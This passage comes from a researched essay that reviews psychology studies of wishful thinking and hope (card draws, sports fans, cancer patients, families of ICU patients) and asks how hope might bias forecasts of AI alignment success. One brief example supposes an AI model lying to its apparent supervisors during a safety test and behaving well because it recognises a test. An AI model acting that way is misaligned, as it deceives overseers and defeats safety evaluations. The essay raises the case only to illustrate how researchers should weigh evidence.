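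Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, proposed that people in these experiments are mostly realistic about the odds and wishful only when they guess. They call a prediction a guess if it feels arbitrary to the person making it. Any prediction is a guess when five of the ten cards are marked. When four are marked, a person can still tell herself that a marked card is less likely but that she thinks one will come up this time.

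They compared this explanation with three others. Experimenters might have hinted at the answer through their tone of voice, since they knew which cards paid. People might have misjudged the evidence, so that four marked cards seemed like more when a marked card was good news. Or people might have required less evidence to predict something good than to predict something bad. Someone with this bias would predict the good outcome if they thought it 40% likely, but would predict the bad one only if they thought it more than 50% likely.

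The team first removed the opportunity for hints and still found the effect, so hints can't account for it. Fifteen students made predictions about 30 decks of ten cards, each with two kinds of marking, such as blue and orange. Drawing one of the markings would win a student $1, lose her $1 or make no difference, and each correct prediction earned 25 cents. A computer showed the students what that marking was worth and recorded their predictions, so the experimenter knew neither. Students predicted the marking 68.7% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50% when it made no difference, and 38% when it would lose them a dollar.

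In the second experiment, some students answered trivia questions instead, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. They would receive a dollar if the blue whale was louder, whatever they answered, and a separate 25 cents for answering correctly. Students chose an answer 5.6 percentage points more often when it would gain them a dollar than when it would lose them one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference for cards was 26 points. If wanting an answer made people misjudge the evidence or require less of it, it should have affected trivia at least as much as cards. Windschitl and colleagues argue that someone who knows a little about lions and whales would feel inconsistent if she thought "lion" and answered "blue whale".

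They then added questions that almost nobody knows anything useful about, such as whether Andrew Jenkins or Edward Walker invented the lava lamp. People had to guess, and the bias returned. They chose an answer 48.3% of the time when it would gain them a dollar and 30.8% when it would lose them one. Later they gave a probability for each answer, and the money had no detectable effect on those probabilities. For the hardest questions, 71% of the estimates were exactly 50%. So wishes can influence what people predict without influencing their credences, although this test was somewhat lenient because the students gave the probabilities at the end of the session, on a form that didn't remind them which answers paid.

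The trivia results are also consistent with a modest bias when people have some knowledge. In the third experiment, students chose the ordinary trivia answers 61.7% of the time when doing so would gain them a dollar and 52.8% when it would lose them one. This difference was not significant either, but was in the same direction as the earlier one. With only 39 students in one experiment and 30 in the other, the tests could easily have missed a real effect of several percentage points.

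The most direct comparison came from asking the same question about the cards and changing only the form of the answer. Students who had to click one of two buttons chose the marking 72.3% of the time when it would gain them a dollar and 37.7% when it would lose them one. Other students used a slider that ran from certainty of one marking to certainty of the other, and their average positions were 52.8% and 47.8%. The slider reduced the difference from about 35 points to 5, and the remaining 5 points narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.08) in a group of about two dozen students. The experiment clearly shows that likelihood judgments are less biased than predictions, but it doesn't rule out some bias in them.

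In a final experiment, students used sliders to give first a "statistical assessment" of each draw and then their "hunch or intuition". Wanting a card had no detectable effect on the assessment but raised the hunch, even though the instructions didn't suggest that hunches should be optimistic. Wishful guessing can therefore affect a likelihood judgment even when it is given on a scale. If a researcher adds up the ways alignment could fail and arrives at 30%, her figure resembles the students' assessments, but if she gives 30% as a gut feeling, it may be closer to a hunch. People usually report both kinds of figure as p(doom) without saying which they mean.

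### Chance and ignorance

People can be uncertain because an event is random, such as a card draw (aleatory uncertainty), or because they don't know enough about something already settled, such as how loud a whale is (epistemic uncertainty). If wishful predictions depended on randomness, they would matter less for alignment, where much of the uncertainty is about how AI systems work and whether particular methods will succeed.

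Windschitl, Miller and colleagues tested this in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* by racing toy cars down a sloping board. In the first study, 53 students each chose a team by picking one of two covers, under which the researchers had randomly placed the teams. Students received a snack if their team won enough races. Before each race, they could examine both cars for clues to how fast each would be, such as good materials or damage. Half of the races were on smooth, narrow tracks. The rest were over a haphazard arrangement of posts, rough strips and dried caulk, where the slower-looking car won much more often than on the smooth tracks.

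The researchers didn't find more wishful predictions on the bumpy course, though they had expected to, because a student could tell herself that anything might happen there. Predictions were more wishful when the cars were evenly matched. When the cars looked equally fast, students on the yellow team picked the yellow car to win 74.6% of the time, while students on the blue team picked it 43% of the time. When the yellow car looked faster, the figures were 85.3% and 82.5%, and the difference was not significant. Adding more obstacles made no difference in a later study, and neither did hanging a sign above the board that said "Opportunity Parkway" or "Hazard Parkway".

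They also tried an online game in which two robots competed to find the grid with more squares of a particular colour. The 256 participants saw the grids for four seconds and had to do extra work, finding a spelling mistake, each time their own robot lost. For some participants, the winner depended only on the number of squares, so anyone with time to count could have known the result. They still predicted a robot's victory about 13 percentage points more often when the robot was theirs. For the rest, the computer compared only one randomly chosen section of each grid, and the difference was about 20 points. Across all the studies with cars and robots, the average effect of wanting an outcome was large (d = 1.11, where d is a standardised difference like g), and randomness did not reliably change it.

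These results weaken one part of the biased-guessing explanation, because people make wishful predictions even when no randomness is involved and the question is less hopeless than the one about the lava lamp. The other part, that wishes matter most when the evidence is balanced, fits the results well. Vagueness may also make predictions more wishful. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lench and colleagues told people the probability of drawing a winning or losing card as a range. People's predictions were more wishful when the range was 10–50% than when it was 20–40%, although both ranges have the same midpoint.

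But the main results with cars and robots all concern which competitor people predicted would win. The researchers warn against assuming that people simply predict the outcome they think more probable, and they say the experiments should be repeated with likelihood judgments.

### Do people care enough in the laboratory?

The outcomes in these experiments were worth a dollar, a snack or a few seconds of proofreading. People who study alignment may think their own and their children's lives depend on the outcome. A wish for a dollar may be too weak to affect a probability estimate even if a much stronger wish would.

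Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, made this objection and studied people who already cared a great deal. In each of the 17 weeks of the 2008 National Football League (NFL) season, they asked fans to predict the winner and margin of victory of the coming games. The final sample was the 386 fans, out of 728, who completed at least 14 of the weekly surveys. Fans earned more for accurate margins, but the amounts were small, averaging $10.25 for the season. The best forecaster each week received a $50 gift card.

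The fans predicted wins for their favourite teams 69% of the time, and the weekly figure never fell below 60%. Those teams won half of their games. The fans predicted wins for other teams about 50% of the time.

Massey and colleagues found that fans were 19 percentage points more likely to predict a victory for a team if it was their favourite. This might be because fans support good teams or know more about them, so the researchers controlled for bookmakers' point spreads (the expected margins of victory or defeat), teams' records, the price of tickets that paid out if a team reached the championship game, and how much the fans knew and watched. These adjustments reduced the gap to 16 points. Fans also predicted more victories for other teams they liked.

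Half of the fans rated how much they wanted their favourite team to win each week. When this rating was one standard deviation higher, the chance that they would predict a victory was 5 points higher. This comparison is useful because it draws on how much fans wanted a win, not just on whether they supported the team. But the fans gave the ratings after making their predictions, so predicting a win may have made them want it more. Massey and colleagues measured how much fans wanted a win and not how hopeful they felt, so the study can't separate hope from desire.

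The bias persisted through the season, although the fans learned every week how wrong they had been. It declined slightly at first and then grew again. Over the same period, the fans' predictions about their favourite teams became more closely correlated with the results. Correlation can improve while the bias remains, because a forecaster who overestimates every day's temperature by ten degrees can still be very good at telling warm days from cool ones. The evidence for learning is fragile, however, because accuracy did not improve when Massey and colleagues used the predicted margins instead of the predicted winners.

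Feedback on close games gave the fans little reason to change their predictions, so their persistent bias doesn't show that an alignment researcher would remain prone to wishful thinking after years of clear feedback. A fan who always picks her team in evenly matched games will be right half the time, and no other method would do better. Her bias makes her less accurate only when she predicts unlikely victories or margins that are too big.

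### What a predicted winner reveals

The bias was largest when the two teams were evenly matched. Fans picked their favourite team to win in about 70% of predictions when the point spread implied a 50% chance, and in about half when it implied a 30% chance. No fan gave a probability, so the 70% figure doesn't show that fans saw a 50% chance as a 70% chance, although Massey and colleagues describe it that way.

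The same share could result from very different effects on credence. Suppose 40% of fans think an even game could go either way, 30% think their team will probably win, and 30% think it will probably lose. If the undecided fans all pick their own team, 70% of fans will predict a victory, even though wanting their team to win has not changed anyone's credence. This is the same kind of wishful guessing found with the lava lamp.

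Alternatively, suppose that neutral observers' estimates of a team's chances in an even game follow a bell curve around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that each observer predicts a win for the team she puts above 50%. Half of them will pick each team. If wanting a team to win raised every estimate of its chances by about 5 points, 70% would pick the team they wanted to win. With a standard deviation of 20 points, reaching 70% would take an increase of about 10 points. The main result is therefore compatible with an average change in credence of 0, 5 or 10 points, so a 20-point change in predictions is no reason to think that credences changed by 20 points.

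Massey and colleagues found the same bias in the predicted margins, which is some evidence against pure guessing, because a fan who was only breaking a tie would have no reason to predict a ten-point win. But she would have to name some margin once she had chosen a winner, so guessing would also produce a small bias in the margins. A margin is still closer to a likelihood judgment than a choice of winner is, since a fan who expects her team to win by 14 points presumably thinks a win is more likely than one who expects it to win by 2.

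Fans could also have predicted victories out of loyalty without believing in them. Massey and colleagues admit that larger rewards for accuracy would not settle this. If the bias remained, the rewards might still have been too small to overcome loyalty. If it shrank, some fans might have predicted a defeat so that they would earn money if their team lost. They think loyalty is an unlikely explanation because the bias extended to other teams the fans liked, varied with how much they wanted a particular victory, and was strongest in close games. The last reason is weaker than the others, because a loyal fan may be willing to predict a win in an even game but too embarrassed to predict one against a much stronger opponent.

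### Predicting a whole season

We can learn more about someone's credence from her forecast of how many games a team will win than from her forecast of a single winner. The number of wins she expects should equal the sum of the probabilities she gives to winning each game. If she gives her team a 60% chance in each of 16 games, she should expect 9.6 wins.

*Optimism Bias in Fans and Sports Reporters*, by Love, Kopeć and Guest, reports a survey from April 2015 that asked 1,116 American fans how many of the coming season's 16 NFL games their favourite and least favourite teams would win. The researchers averaged the answers for each team and then across all 32 teams, so that popular teams would not count for more. Every win is another team's loss, so the true average must be 8. The fans' average was 9.59 for the teams they favoured and 6.10 for the teams they disliked. These averages imply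 chances of about 60% and 38% per game, compared with the 50% implied by 8 wins. If fans were reporting their real expectations, they overestimated their favourites' chances by about 10 percentage points, or roughly 0.4 in log-odds.

Fans who knew more about football were no less optimistic. Those who correctly named the penalty for being offside predicted an average of 10.30 wins for their favourite teams. A team's recent form can't explain the difference between supporters and opponents either. For a team that had won 8 games the season before, the equations that Love and colleagues fitted to the answers estimate that supporters would predict about 9.6 wins and people who disliked the team about 6.1.

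Fans' optimism could have causes other than wanting their team to win, because people choose their teams and learn about them selectively. A supporter may read about her own team's new players all spring without noticing that its rivals have also improved. Before the 2014 season, ESPN had one reporter for each team predict that team's results, and the predictions averaged 8.93 wins. The average has to be 8, so the reporters' excess was 0.93, more than half of the fans' excess of 1.59. The comparison is rough because the forecasts were for different seasons, and Love and colleagues think that reporters may come to have an interest in the success of the teams they cover. If the reporters had no such interest, though, paying more attention to one team could explain much of the fans' optimism.

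Someone who has spent years on one approach to alignment is also in a position a little like the reporters'. She probably wants the approach to work, but she also knows its recent progress in much more detail than the problems other groups have found. Either her hope or her uneven knowledge could lead her to give a high estimate. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how she would judge the same evidence about an approach she had no reason to favour.

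### Fear of a bad outcome

People in the NFL studies had strong wishes, but these were not randomly assigned. Most of the laboratory experiments did use random assignment, but the participants' wishes were not strong. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) used a threat in the laboratory to give people a stronger reason to want one answer. It tested the idea, which some economists have modeled formally, that people believe comforting things because doing so relieves their anxiety about the future.

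In five experiments with 1,714 participants, researchers briefly showed people patterns and asked them to identify what they had seen. According to Neuroscience News, the patterns included stripes at different angles and coloured dots. Some patterns meant that the participant might receive a mild electric shock (in the laboratory) or lose money (online). People were less likely to identify a pattern correctly when it threatened a shock or a loss. Because the same patterns could be harmless or threatening, a wish to avoid bad news explains the errors better than poor eyesight does.

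People made the mistakes more often when the patterns were more ambiguous. Larger rewards for accuracy reduced the mistakes only when people could make the pattern clearer by concentrating harder. This could be a problem for anyone judging alignment results, because more effort doesn't always make an ambiguous safety test clearer.

Engelmann and colleagues found no wishful thinking when the patterns were associated with winning money, and they conclude that negative emotions are an important cause of wishful thinking. If so, the many experiments with small prizes may underestimate how much wishful thinking there is about catastrophes. Someone who hopes that alignment will succeed is largely hoping to avoid a disaster, so she is more like a participant facing a possible shock than one hoping to win money.

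The card experiments don't fit this conclusion well. When Windschitl and colleagues asked students for their hunches, the possibility of gaining a dollar made the students more optimistic, while the possibility of losing one had no effect compared with a card worth nothing. Several differences between the tasks could explain the disagreement. A shock is more frightening than losing a dollar, and the students were forecasting a draw from a deck whose contents they knew, while Engelmann's participants were trying to identify something they had just seen. Misidentifying a pattern also differs from overestimating a probability. A researcher estimating the chance of alignment success has to interpret individual results, as Engelmann's participants did, and then forecast from them, as the students did. Fear could make her misread a result as good news and so raise her estimate, even if she kept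 her wishes out of the forecast itself.

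## Do more hopeful people give higher estimates?

The experiments with cards, darts and toy cars varied how much people wanted an outcome. Fewer researchers have asked people how hopeful they are, or tried to make them more hopeful, and then looked at their expectations. When hope and high estimates go together, the estimate may have caused the hope, or good news may have caused both.

### Hopeful pessimists

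*Giving hope a sporting chance* (Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt, 2016) compared hope with optimism among football fans and voters. The researchers surveyed 109 spectators before four South Australian matches, each between a team near the bottom of the league and one near the top. They also surveyed 79 voters before the 2014 South Australian election about the local candidate each voter wanted to win. *The Psychology of Hope* (Bury, 2017) reports the results in full.

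Fans and voters estimated their side's chance of winning, from 0% to 100%. They then rated how optimistic and how hopeful they were on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers didn't define either word, because a definition could have made the answers reflect their own theory.

| Group | People | Average estimate of winning | Optimism | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans of top teams | 43 | 85% | 5.95 | 6.30 |
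| Fans of bottom teams | 66 | 32% | 2.98 | 4.82 |
| Voters | 79 | 43% | 3.48 | 4.53 |

Optimism followed the estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.82 among fans of the bottom teams and 0.81 among voters. Hope was less closely related to the estimates, with correlations of 0.49 among those fans and 0.42 among voters. Going by the squared correlations, the estimates can account for about two-thirds of the variation in optimism, but only about a quarter of the variation in the fans' hope and less than a fifth in the voters'. Fans of the bottom teams rated their hope 1.83 points higher than their optimism. For fans of the top teams, the difference was 0.35 points and not statistically significant, and many of them seemed puzzled that hope and optimism were separate questions.

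The researchers predicted that when people care a lot about a result, their hope jumps as soon as success becomes possible, levels off, and climbs again once success is likely, while their optimism rises in a straight line. They measured how much fans cared by asking how much they wanted to win and how important supporting the team was to their identity. The predicted curve appeared in both studies among people who cared more than average. The researchers conclude that hope differs most from optimism when success is possible but improbable, because optimism, unlike hope, requires a person to expect success.

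The evidence for the exact curve is rather weak. In each study, it depends on one statistically significant term in a seven-term equation. Three of the terms allow the curve to differ between people who care more and people who care less. Adding them explained another 7% of the variation in hope among fans and 4% among voters, and neither improvement was statistically significant. But the averages in the table still show that many people feel fairly hopeful about something they think is unlikely.

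These fans are better evidence than Martin's story of Alan and Bess, since nobody stipulated their credences. But hope might still have raised their estimates. A fan who says 20% and feels very hopeful might have said 10% if she had felt no hope, yet she would appear in the survey as a realistic person with a strong hope. The positive correlation doesn't show whether hope raised the estimates either, because everyone answered all the questions in one sitting.

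If wishful thinking raised people's estimates, those who cared more about a result should have given higher ones. Bury found a correlation between caring and estimates of 0.12 among fans of the bottom teams and close to zero among voters (the thesis gives both 0.01 and 0.08), and he concludes that wishful thinking did not seem to affect the estimates. With only 66 fans, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.35. At the upper end, a fan who cared one standard deviation more than another would give an estimate about 7 percentage points higher.

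The fans' averages also suggest that some fans were too optimistic. Supporters of the top teams gave their own side an 85% chance, and supporters of the bottom teams gave theirs 32%. These teams played each other in the same four matches, so the two figures should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 117%. The comparison is rough because the two groups may not have been spread evenly over the matches. If both groups were equally overoptimistic, each overestimated its team's chances by 8 or 9 points, close to the 10 points implied by NFL fans' forecasts of a whole season. The excess could come from wanting to win or from knowing more about one's own team, and it isn't evidence that feeling hopeful raised the estimates further.

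In later experiments, Bury varied the chance of success and had people choose between "hope" and "optimism". They tended to choose hope when the chance was low and optimism when it was high. Because Bury controlled the chance, these experiments can show that a person's estimate affects her hope, but they can't test whether her hope affects her estimate.

He also followed people over time, which is more relevant to anyone who has to stay hopeful for years. Among those who cared most about the outcome, optimism declined but hope did not. This suggests that lasting hope doesn't reliably keep expectations up, although their optimism might have fallen further without it. He also measured optimism with ratings, which are not probability estimates.

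### Hope as a trait

In *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, Lu, Efendić and Feldman measured how hopeful people were about life in general. They ran a registered replication of Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner's well-known 2001 study of emotion and risk, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the team collected any data.

Lerner and Keltner argued that an emotion's effect on judgment depends on how it makes people see events, not only on how pleasant it is. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but a frightened person sees events as uncertain and out of her control, while an angry person sees them as certain and controllable. So fearful people should judge risks pessimistically and angry people optimistically. Lu and colleagues extended this argument to hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, goes with uncertainty and a lack of control. They therefore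 predicted that more hopeful people would be less optimistic about risks, at least when events were ambiguous.

They surveyed 780 American online workers. Each person filled in questionnaires on hope, fear, anger and happiness, then rated their chances of experiencing 23 possible future events, such as having a heart attack within ten years or doubling their income. They rated their chances relative to other workers of the same age and gender, from −4 (very much less likely) to 4 (very much more likely).

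The result was the opposite of the prediction. People who scored higher on hope were more optimistic, with a correlation of 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.53). The correlation was −0.39 for fear and −0.15 for anger. When Lu and colleagues took all four emotions into account together, hope still went with more optimism and fear with less, while anger now went with more, as Lerner and Keltner had said it should. For ambiguous events alone the correlation between hope and optimism was 0.43, although the theory implied that it should be negative. (A draft of the report states in its discussion that hope had no positive effect on optimism about risks, which contradicts the draft's own tables.)

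A correlation of 0.48 is large for this kind of research. A respondent one standard deviation more hopeful than average rated her chances about 0.4 points better on the survey's nine-point scale.

This is weak evidence that hope biases estimates, largely because the team measured hope with Snyder's scale, and a high score on that scale is already close to an expectation of success. Someone who pursues her goals with determination has good reason to expect a better job offer than her peers, and she may well get one. Nobody checked which events happened, so the results don't show which answers were biased and which were correct. The team also didn't ask people how much they hoped for any particular event.

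After accounting for the other emotions, more hopeful people still expected more good events, but they did not expect to avoid more of the bad ones. Hope for alignment success is also mostly about avoiding something bad, but the bad events here were personal misfortunes such as a broken bone or a stolen car, so the comparison is weak.

The survey can't show whether hope causes confidence. Years of good luck could make someone both hopeful and confident, and so could a cheerful temperament, since hope and happiness had a correlation of 0.69. Lerner and Keltner induced emotions in a fourth experiment to test for causes, but Lu and colleagues left it out of their replication.

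### Making people hope more

An experimenter can rule out these alternative causes by raising the hope of randomly chosen people. *The Role of Hope in Financial Risk Seeking*, by Reimann, Nenkov and colleagues, used this method to test whether hope makes people gamble. In one experiment, 151 adults imagined that they owed $20,000 and had won $10,000 on the quiz show *Jeopardy*, with one round to go. Half concentrated on a strong yearning to pay off the debt. The other half read that they had no strong wish to repay it yet, because no interest was due for a year. Some people in each half also learned that they had taken a major pay cut, which threatened their chances of repaying. Everyone then decided how much of the $10,000 to bet.

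| | Low hope | High hope |
|---|---|---|
| Pay unchanged | $4,022 | $2,759 |
| Pay cut | $2,521 | $4,172 |

Stronger hope made people bet less when nothing threatened the outcome and more when something did. If hope only made people more confident of winning, it should have raised their bets in both cases. Reimann and colleagues argue that hopeful people are instead motivated to avoid losses while things are going well and to chase gains once the outcome is in danger. That would be a change in their attitude to risk, which Rioux's account allows without any change in credence. But nobody asked the players how likely they were to answer correctly, so the bets could still reflect changed estimates in one or both cases.

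The players did rate how much the information about their pay had shaken their confidence that they could repay the debt. Those who learned of a pay cut averaged 4.91 out of 7, compared with 4.11 for the others. The high-hope and low-hope groups did not differ detectably, so inducing hope didn't noticeably protect people's confidence from bad news. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to raising hope and then measuring an expectation, and it has the advantage of random assignment. But it involved an imaginary debt and a few minutes of induced feeling, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a small effect.

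Even this experiment doesn't separate hope from desire. Reimann and colleagues define hope as yearning for an outcome that is possible but uncertain, and they raised it by telling people how strongly they wanted to repay. To check that this worked, they asked people about their hope and their desire and averaged the two answers. The results therefore can't show what happens when people follow the advice to stay hopeful, which doesn't require wanting the outcome more.

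In another experiment, 56 students imagined saving for graduate school and then learned that their investments had lost 10% in a year. Their confidence that they would save enough fell slightly, and their hope fell too, from 6.50 to 5.75. Bad news can therefore reduce hope. (The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper describes a scale from 1 to 7 but gives the high-hope group an average of 7.17.)

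### When a hope is in danger

Threats can also change how hopeful people handle evidence. Reimann and colleagues describe 2007 research by de Mello, MacInnis and Stewart on students who hoped to do well in their midterm exams. Some of the students read in a scientific abstract that stress does not affect how well the brain performs, which gave them no new reason to worry. These students were then sceptical of claims about a product, distinguished strong arguments from weak ones, and took account of claims that counted against the product.

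People were less careful when something threatened the outcome they hoped for. They gave less weight to negative information and reached more self-serving conclusions. Bury mentions that they might also read more favourable than unfavourable articles before making up their minds.

These findings suggest that hope may not bias people all the time. A hopeful student may judge evidence well until she gets a bad mark, then start to favour anything that promises to help. Averaged over a term, her bias could look small even if it was large in the week when she most needed an accurate forecast. Alignment researchers also get bad news, for instance when a promising method fails.

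Because the researchers controlled the threat, they can say that it changed the students' reasoning. But a frightening abstract might make anyone reason badly, so attributing the change to hope also requires a comparison with students who face the same threat and hope for less. Another limitation is that the students were judging products, not their own chances. Bury points out that such selective reading may sustain a hope without distorting the person's view of what is possible. Still, a student who reads only the favourable articles will probably overestimate her grade, which is distortion by the same-evidence test.

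### Patients who expect to live

Hopes in laboratory studies last a few minutes, but cancer patients may live with theirs for years. In *The relationship between hope, medical expenditure and survival among advanced cancer patients*, Chay, Huynh and colleagues (2023) followed 195 patients from a survey of 200 people in Singapore with advanced cancer whose oncologists expected them to live a year or less. Of the 195, 180 (92%) said they expected to live at least two more years. The paper reports that 84 died within a year and 31 in the year after that, so only about 41% lived that long.

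The difference between 92% and 41% overstates how far the patients' credences were from the truth, because they answered yes or no instead of giving probabilities. If every patient had thought she had a 55% chance of living two years, all of them could have said yes, and their average credence would have been only 14 points too high.

The oncologists were also wrong, since more than half of these patients lived longer than the year their doctors had expected. A patient in this group who expected to outlive her prognosis was more likely than not to do so, although researchers often treat the doctor's estimate as correct and any higher estimate from a patient as a mistake.

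Patients who expected to live at least two years had a 41% lower risk of death during the study, even after Chay and colleagues adjusted for how healthy the patients felt. These patients may have been able to tell, when their doctors could not, that they were doing better than their records suggested. Alternatively, expecting to live may have made them seek more care, which would fit with their 6.6 additional planned hospital visits in the following year. The 41% figure is imprecise because only 15 patients did not expect to live two years, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

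Chay and colleagues call the expectation of living two years "illness-related hope". Their study therefore can't show whether hope raises estimates, because a high estimate counts as hope by definition. They also used a general questionnaire, the Herth Hope Index, which covers outlook on the future, readiness to act and connections with other people. Patients' scores on it did not predict how long they lived.

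*Hope, bias and survival expectations of advanced cancer patients* (Finkelstein, Baid and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis of the same survey, did compare the general hope scores with biases in the patients' beliefs. According to Chay and colleagues' summary, patients with higher scores showed more optimism bias and were more likely to accept the risks for patients in general while believing they would do far better themselves. They also more often confused how they felt that day with how long they would live.

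Finkelstein and colleagues conclude that greater hope "exacerbated" these biases, but a single survey can't support a causal claim. Suppose a new drug relieves a patient's pain without slowing her cancer. Because she feels better, she becomes more hopeful and also expects to live longer. Her hope and her mistaken estimate would occur together, but the drug would have caused both. The Herth index also includes questions about positive expectancy, so some of the correlation may come from asking about expectations twice.

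A general hope score is little help in working out what a patient is hoping for. *Hope in Hospitalized Patients with Terminal Cancer* reports that patients' hope was strongest about religion and spirituality and weakest about their chances of recovery. A patient could therefore score high because of her faith while having almost no hope of a cure. Bury cites research in which terminally ill patients, as they got worse, went from hoping for a cure to hoping to live longer than expected or to have little pain.

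This could explain how hope stays high while estimates fall. *Hope and Distress Are Not Associated With the Brain Tumor Stage* found that patients with higher-grade tumours expected less from treatment but, like Bury's fans, were no less hopeful. The researchers questioned them only around the time of surgery, so the study can't show what the same patients would have expected with less hope.

Patients often say that good and bad news changes how hopeful they are. *Psychosocial Aspects of Living Long Term with Advanced Cancer*, a review of research on people who live with the disease for years, reports that good treatment results made them more hopeful, while bad results or progression of the disease could take away their hope entirely. Few of the studies it covers measured hope with numbers. Hopeful patients may therefore have higher expectations simply because they have had better news,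 though hope could also raise expectations.

### Why relatives disagree with doctors

Relatives of critically ill patients often give better odds than the doctors do, and hope is only one possible reason. Suppose a doctor tells a woman that her father has a 10% chance of recovering, and she later says his chance is 50%. She may think the doctor said 50%. She may have understood the doctor but believe he or she is wrong. Or she may believe the 10% figure but say 50% because it helps her stay hopeful.

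A researcher can identify the misunderstanding by asking her for her own estimate and her best guess at the doctor's. She has misunderstood if both are 50%, but not if she gives 50% as her own and 10% as the doctor's. She could give those two different numbers either because she disagrees with the doctor or because she is only keeping her spirits up. To find out which, a researcher could ask her why the numbers differ, or look at what she does. If she is quietly arranging a funeral, her credence is probably nearer to 10%, though people can also prepare for a death they think only fairly likely.

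Kiker, Rutz Voumard and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis*, studied the families of 193 people with severe brain injuries. Families and doctors disagreed about the prognosis for 61% of the patients. The researchers found both misunderstandings and real differences in belief, so the disagreement shouldn't all be counted as wishful thinking. Disagreement was more common among families from minority racial groups. It isn't clear why those families would hope more than others, and poor communication or distrust of the hospital seems a more likely explanation. The study compared families at one point in time, so it can show how often each kind of disagreement occurs but not whether hope caused any of it.

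Doctors can be too optimistic as well. Douglas, Daly and Lipson (2017), in *Differences in Predictions for Survival and Expectations for Goals of Care*, asked 264 family decision-makers and 54 doctors whether patients in intensive care would die within three months of leaving hospital. Both groups predicted fewer deaths than occurred. Their predictions were most accurate when they joined the study. Growing hope might explain why later predictions were less accurate, but the patients' illnesses might also have become harder to predict, and we can't tell which from the predictions alone.

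*Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* found that relatives predicted which patients would die in hospital better than chance, but less accurately than doctors. The wording of the question also affected the relatives' accuracy, particularly when it mentioned death. The patient's prospects are the same however the question is worded, so at least some of the relatives' error must come from how they answer and not from what they believe about the illness. For example, a relative who can't bring herself to say that her father will die may answer more accurately when asked whether he will live.

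## By what steps could hope enter a forecast about alignment?

A forecaster makes many small choices between hearing a question and giving a probability, and hope could affect any of them. Krizan and Windschitl describe three stages: searching for evidence, evaluating it and forming a response. They list nine ways wanting an outcome could affect these stages. Four could only raise the estimate, two could only lower it, and three could do either. Psychologists have studied several of the nine in other kinds of judgment, but very few have tested whether they explain biased forecasts. The alignment examples below illustrate how each step would work, but they aren't evidence that researchers take it.

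### Choosing what to look for

People tend to test an idea by looking for evidence that supports it, even if they don't care whether it is true. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people's desires affect which idea they test. A patient with a bad medical result may ask herself whether the test was invalid, find a reason or two to think so, and stop there. If she had asked whether the test was sound, she would have found different reasons.

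Hope can enter a forecast by influencing which evidence a researcher looks for. Suppose she wants to judge the prospects of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. She could search for cases where it has worked or for cases where it has missed something important, and either search will turn up a list of papers. Both lists may be accurate, so checking the papers won't reveal a problem. Her estimate goes wrong if she treats one list as a fair sample of the evidence, and hope caused the error only if it led her to do one search and not the other.

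A forecaster's memory may favour one side before she starts searching for evidence. Krizan and Windschitl imagine someone who will receive $1,000 if a certain company wins a contract. Because she feels warmly towards the company, she may find it easier to recall its long history than its recent layoffs. But the layoffs are more upsetting to her than to a neutral observer, and people tend to give upsetting information more weight. That would make her less optimistic, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

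### Questioning unwelcome results

People often need stronger evidence to accept bad news than good news. In a 1992 experiment by Ditto and Lopez, people took a test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Those who thought the deficiency was harmful took longer to decide that their test was finished, were more likely to repeat it, and rated it as less accurate than those who thought the deficiency didn't matter. Rechecking a serious diagnosis can be sensible, since a false alarm would have serious consequences. But a test doesn't become less accurate because the disease is worse, so the accuracy ratings are better evidence of bias than the rechecking.

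Ziva Kunda found that people also invent explanations that favour them. She told participants that half of American marriages end in divorce, and described a person with six attributes, such as independence, to one group and a person with the six opposite attributes to another. Both groups thought the attributes they shared with the person made divorce less likely, and on average they put their own chance of divorce at 20%. Some of them may have had a low risk, but independence and its opposite can't both make divorce less likely. Krizan and Windschitl think the results suggest that these explanations contributed to the low estimates, though the study doesn't directly show that people questioned unwelcome evidence harder.

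Suppose an AI model fails a safety test by lying to the people who appear to be supervising it. A researcher asks whether the scenario was realistic, whether the scoring program had a bug, and whether the model had recognised that it was being tested. She should ask the same questions about the tests the model passed, because a model that recognises a test might behave well for that reason.

Small differences in scrutiny can have a large effect. Suppose a researcher starts with a credence of 40% in alignment success and reads six independent results. Three are 1.5 times as probable if alignment will succeed as if it will fail, and the other three are 1.5 times as probable if it will fail. On the log-odds scale she starts at about −0.41. Each favourable result adds 0.41 and each unfavourable one subtracts 0.41, so if she weighs them evenly she ends where she began, at 40%. But suppose she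 finds some fault with each unfavourable result and gives it half its proper weight:

log-odds after = −0.41 + (3 × 0.41) − (3 × 0.20) ≈ 0.20

This gives odds of about 1.22, or a credence of 55%. She has read everything and can give a reason for each discount, yet evidence that should have left her estimate unchanged has raised it by 15 points. Reading more would increase the error, and with fifteen results of each kind, the same habit would take her from 40% to 93%.

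A researcher who gives a failed alignment experiment only half its usual weight is sometimes right to do so, because some experiments are poor. People also examine surprising results more closely than expected ones, even when they don't prefer either outcome, so a researcher who already expected success would look harder at a failure. Hope accounts only for any reduction in weight that she wouldn't have made without it. Hope could even lead her to give the failure more weight, since caring a great deal about an outcome can make people more careful with all of the evidence.

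### Do people learn more from good news?

The half-weight in this example is an assumption. The psychologist Tali Sharot and colleagues have tried to measure whether people give bad news less weight. They ask people to estimate their own risk of various misfortunes, tell them how common each misfortune is, then ask for a second estimate. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014) calls the gap between the first estimate and the figure people receive the "estimation error". If people learn from the figures, larger errors should lead to larger changes in their estimates. The group had previously found that people learned more from their errors when the figures were good news than when they were bad news.

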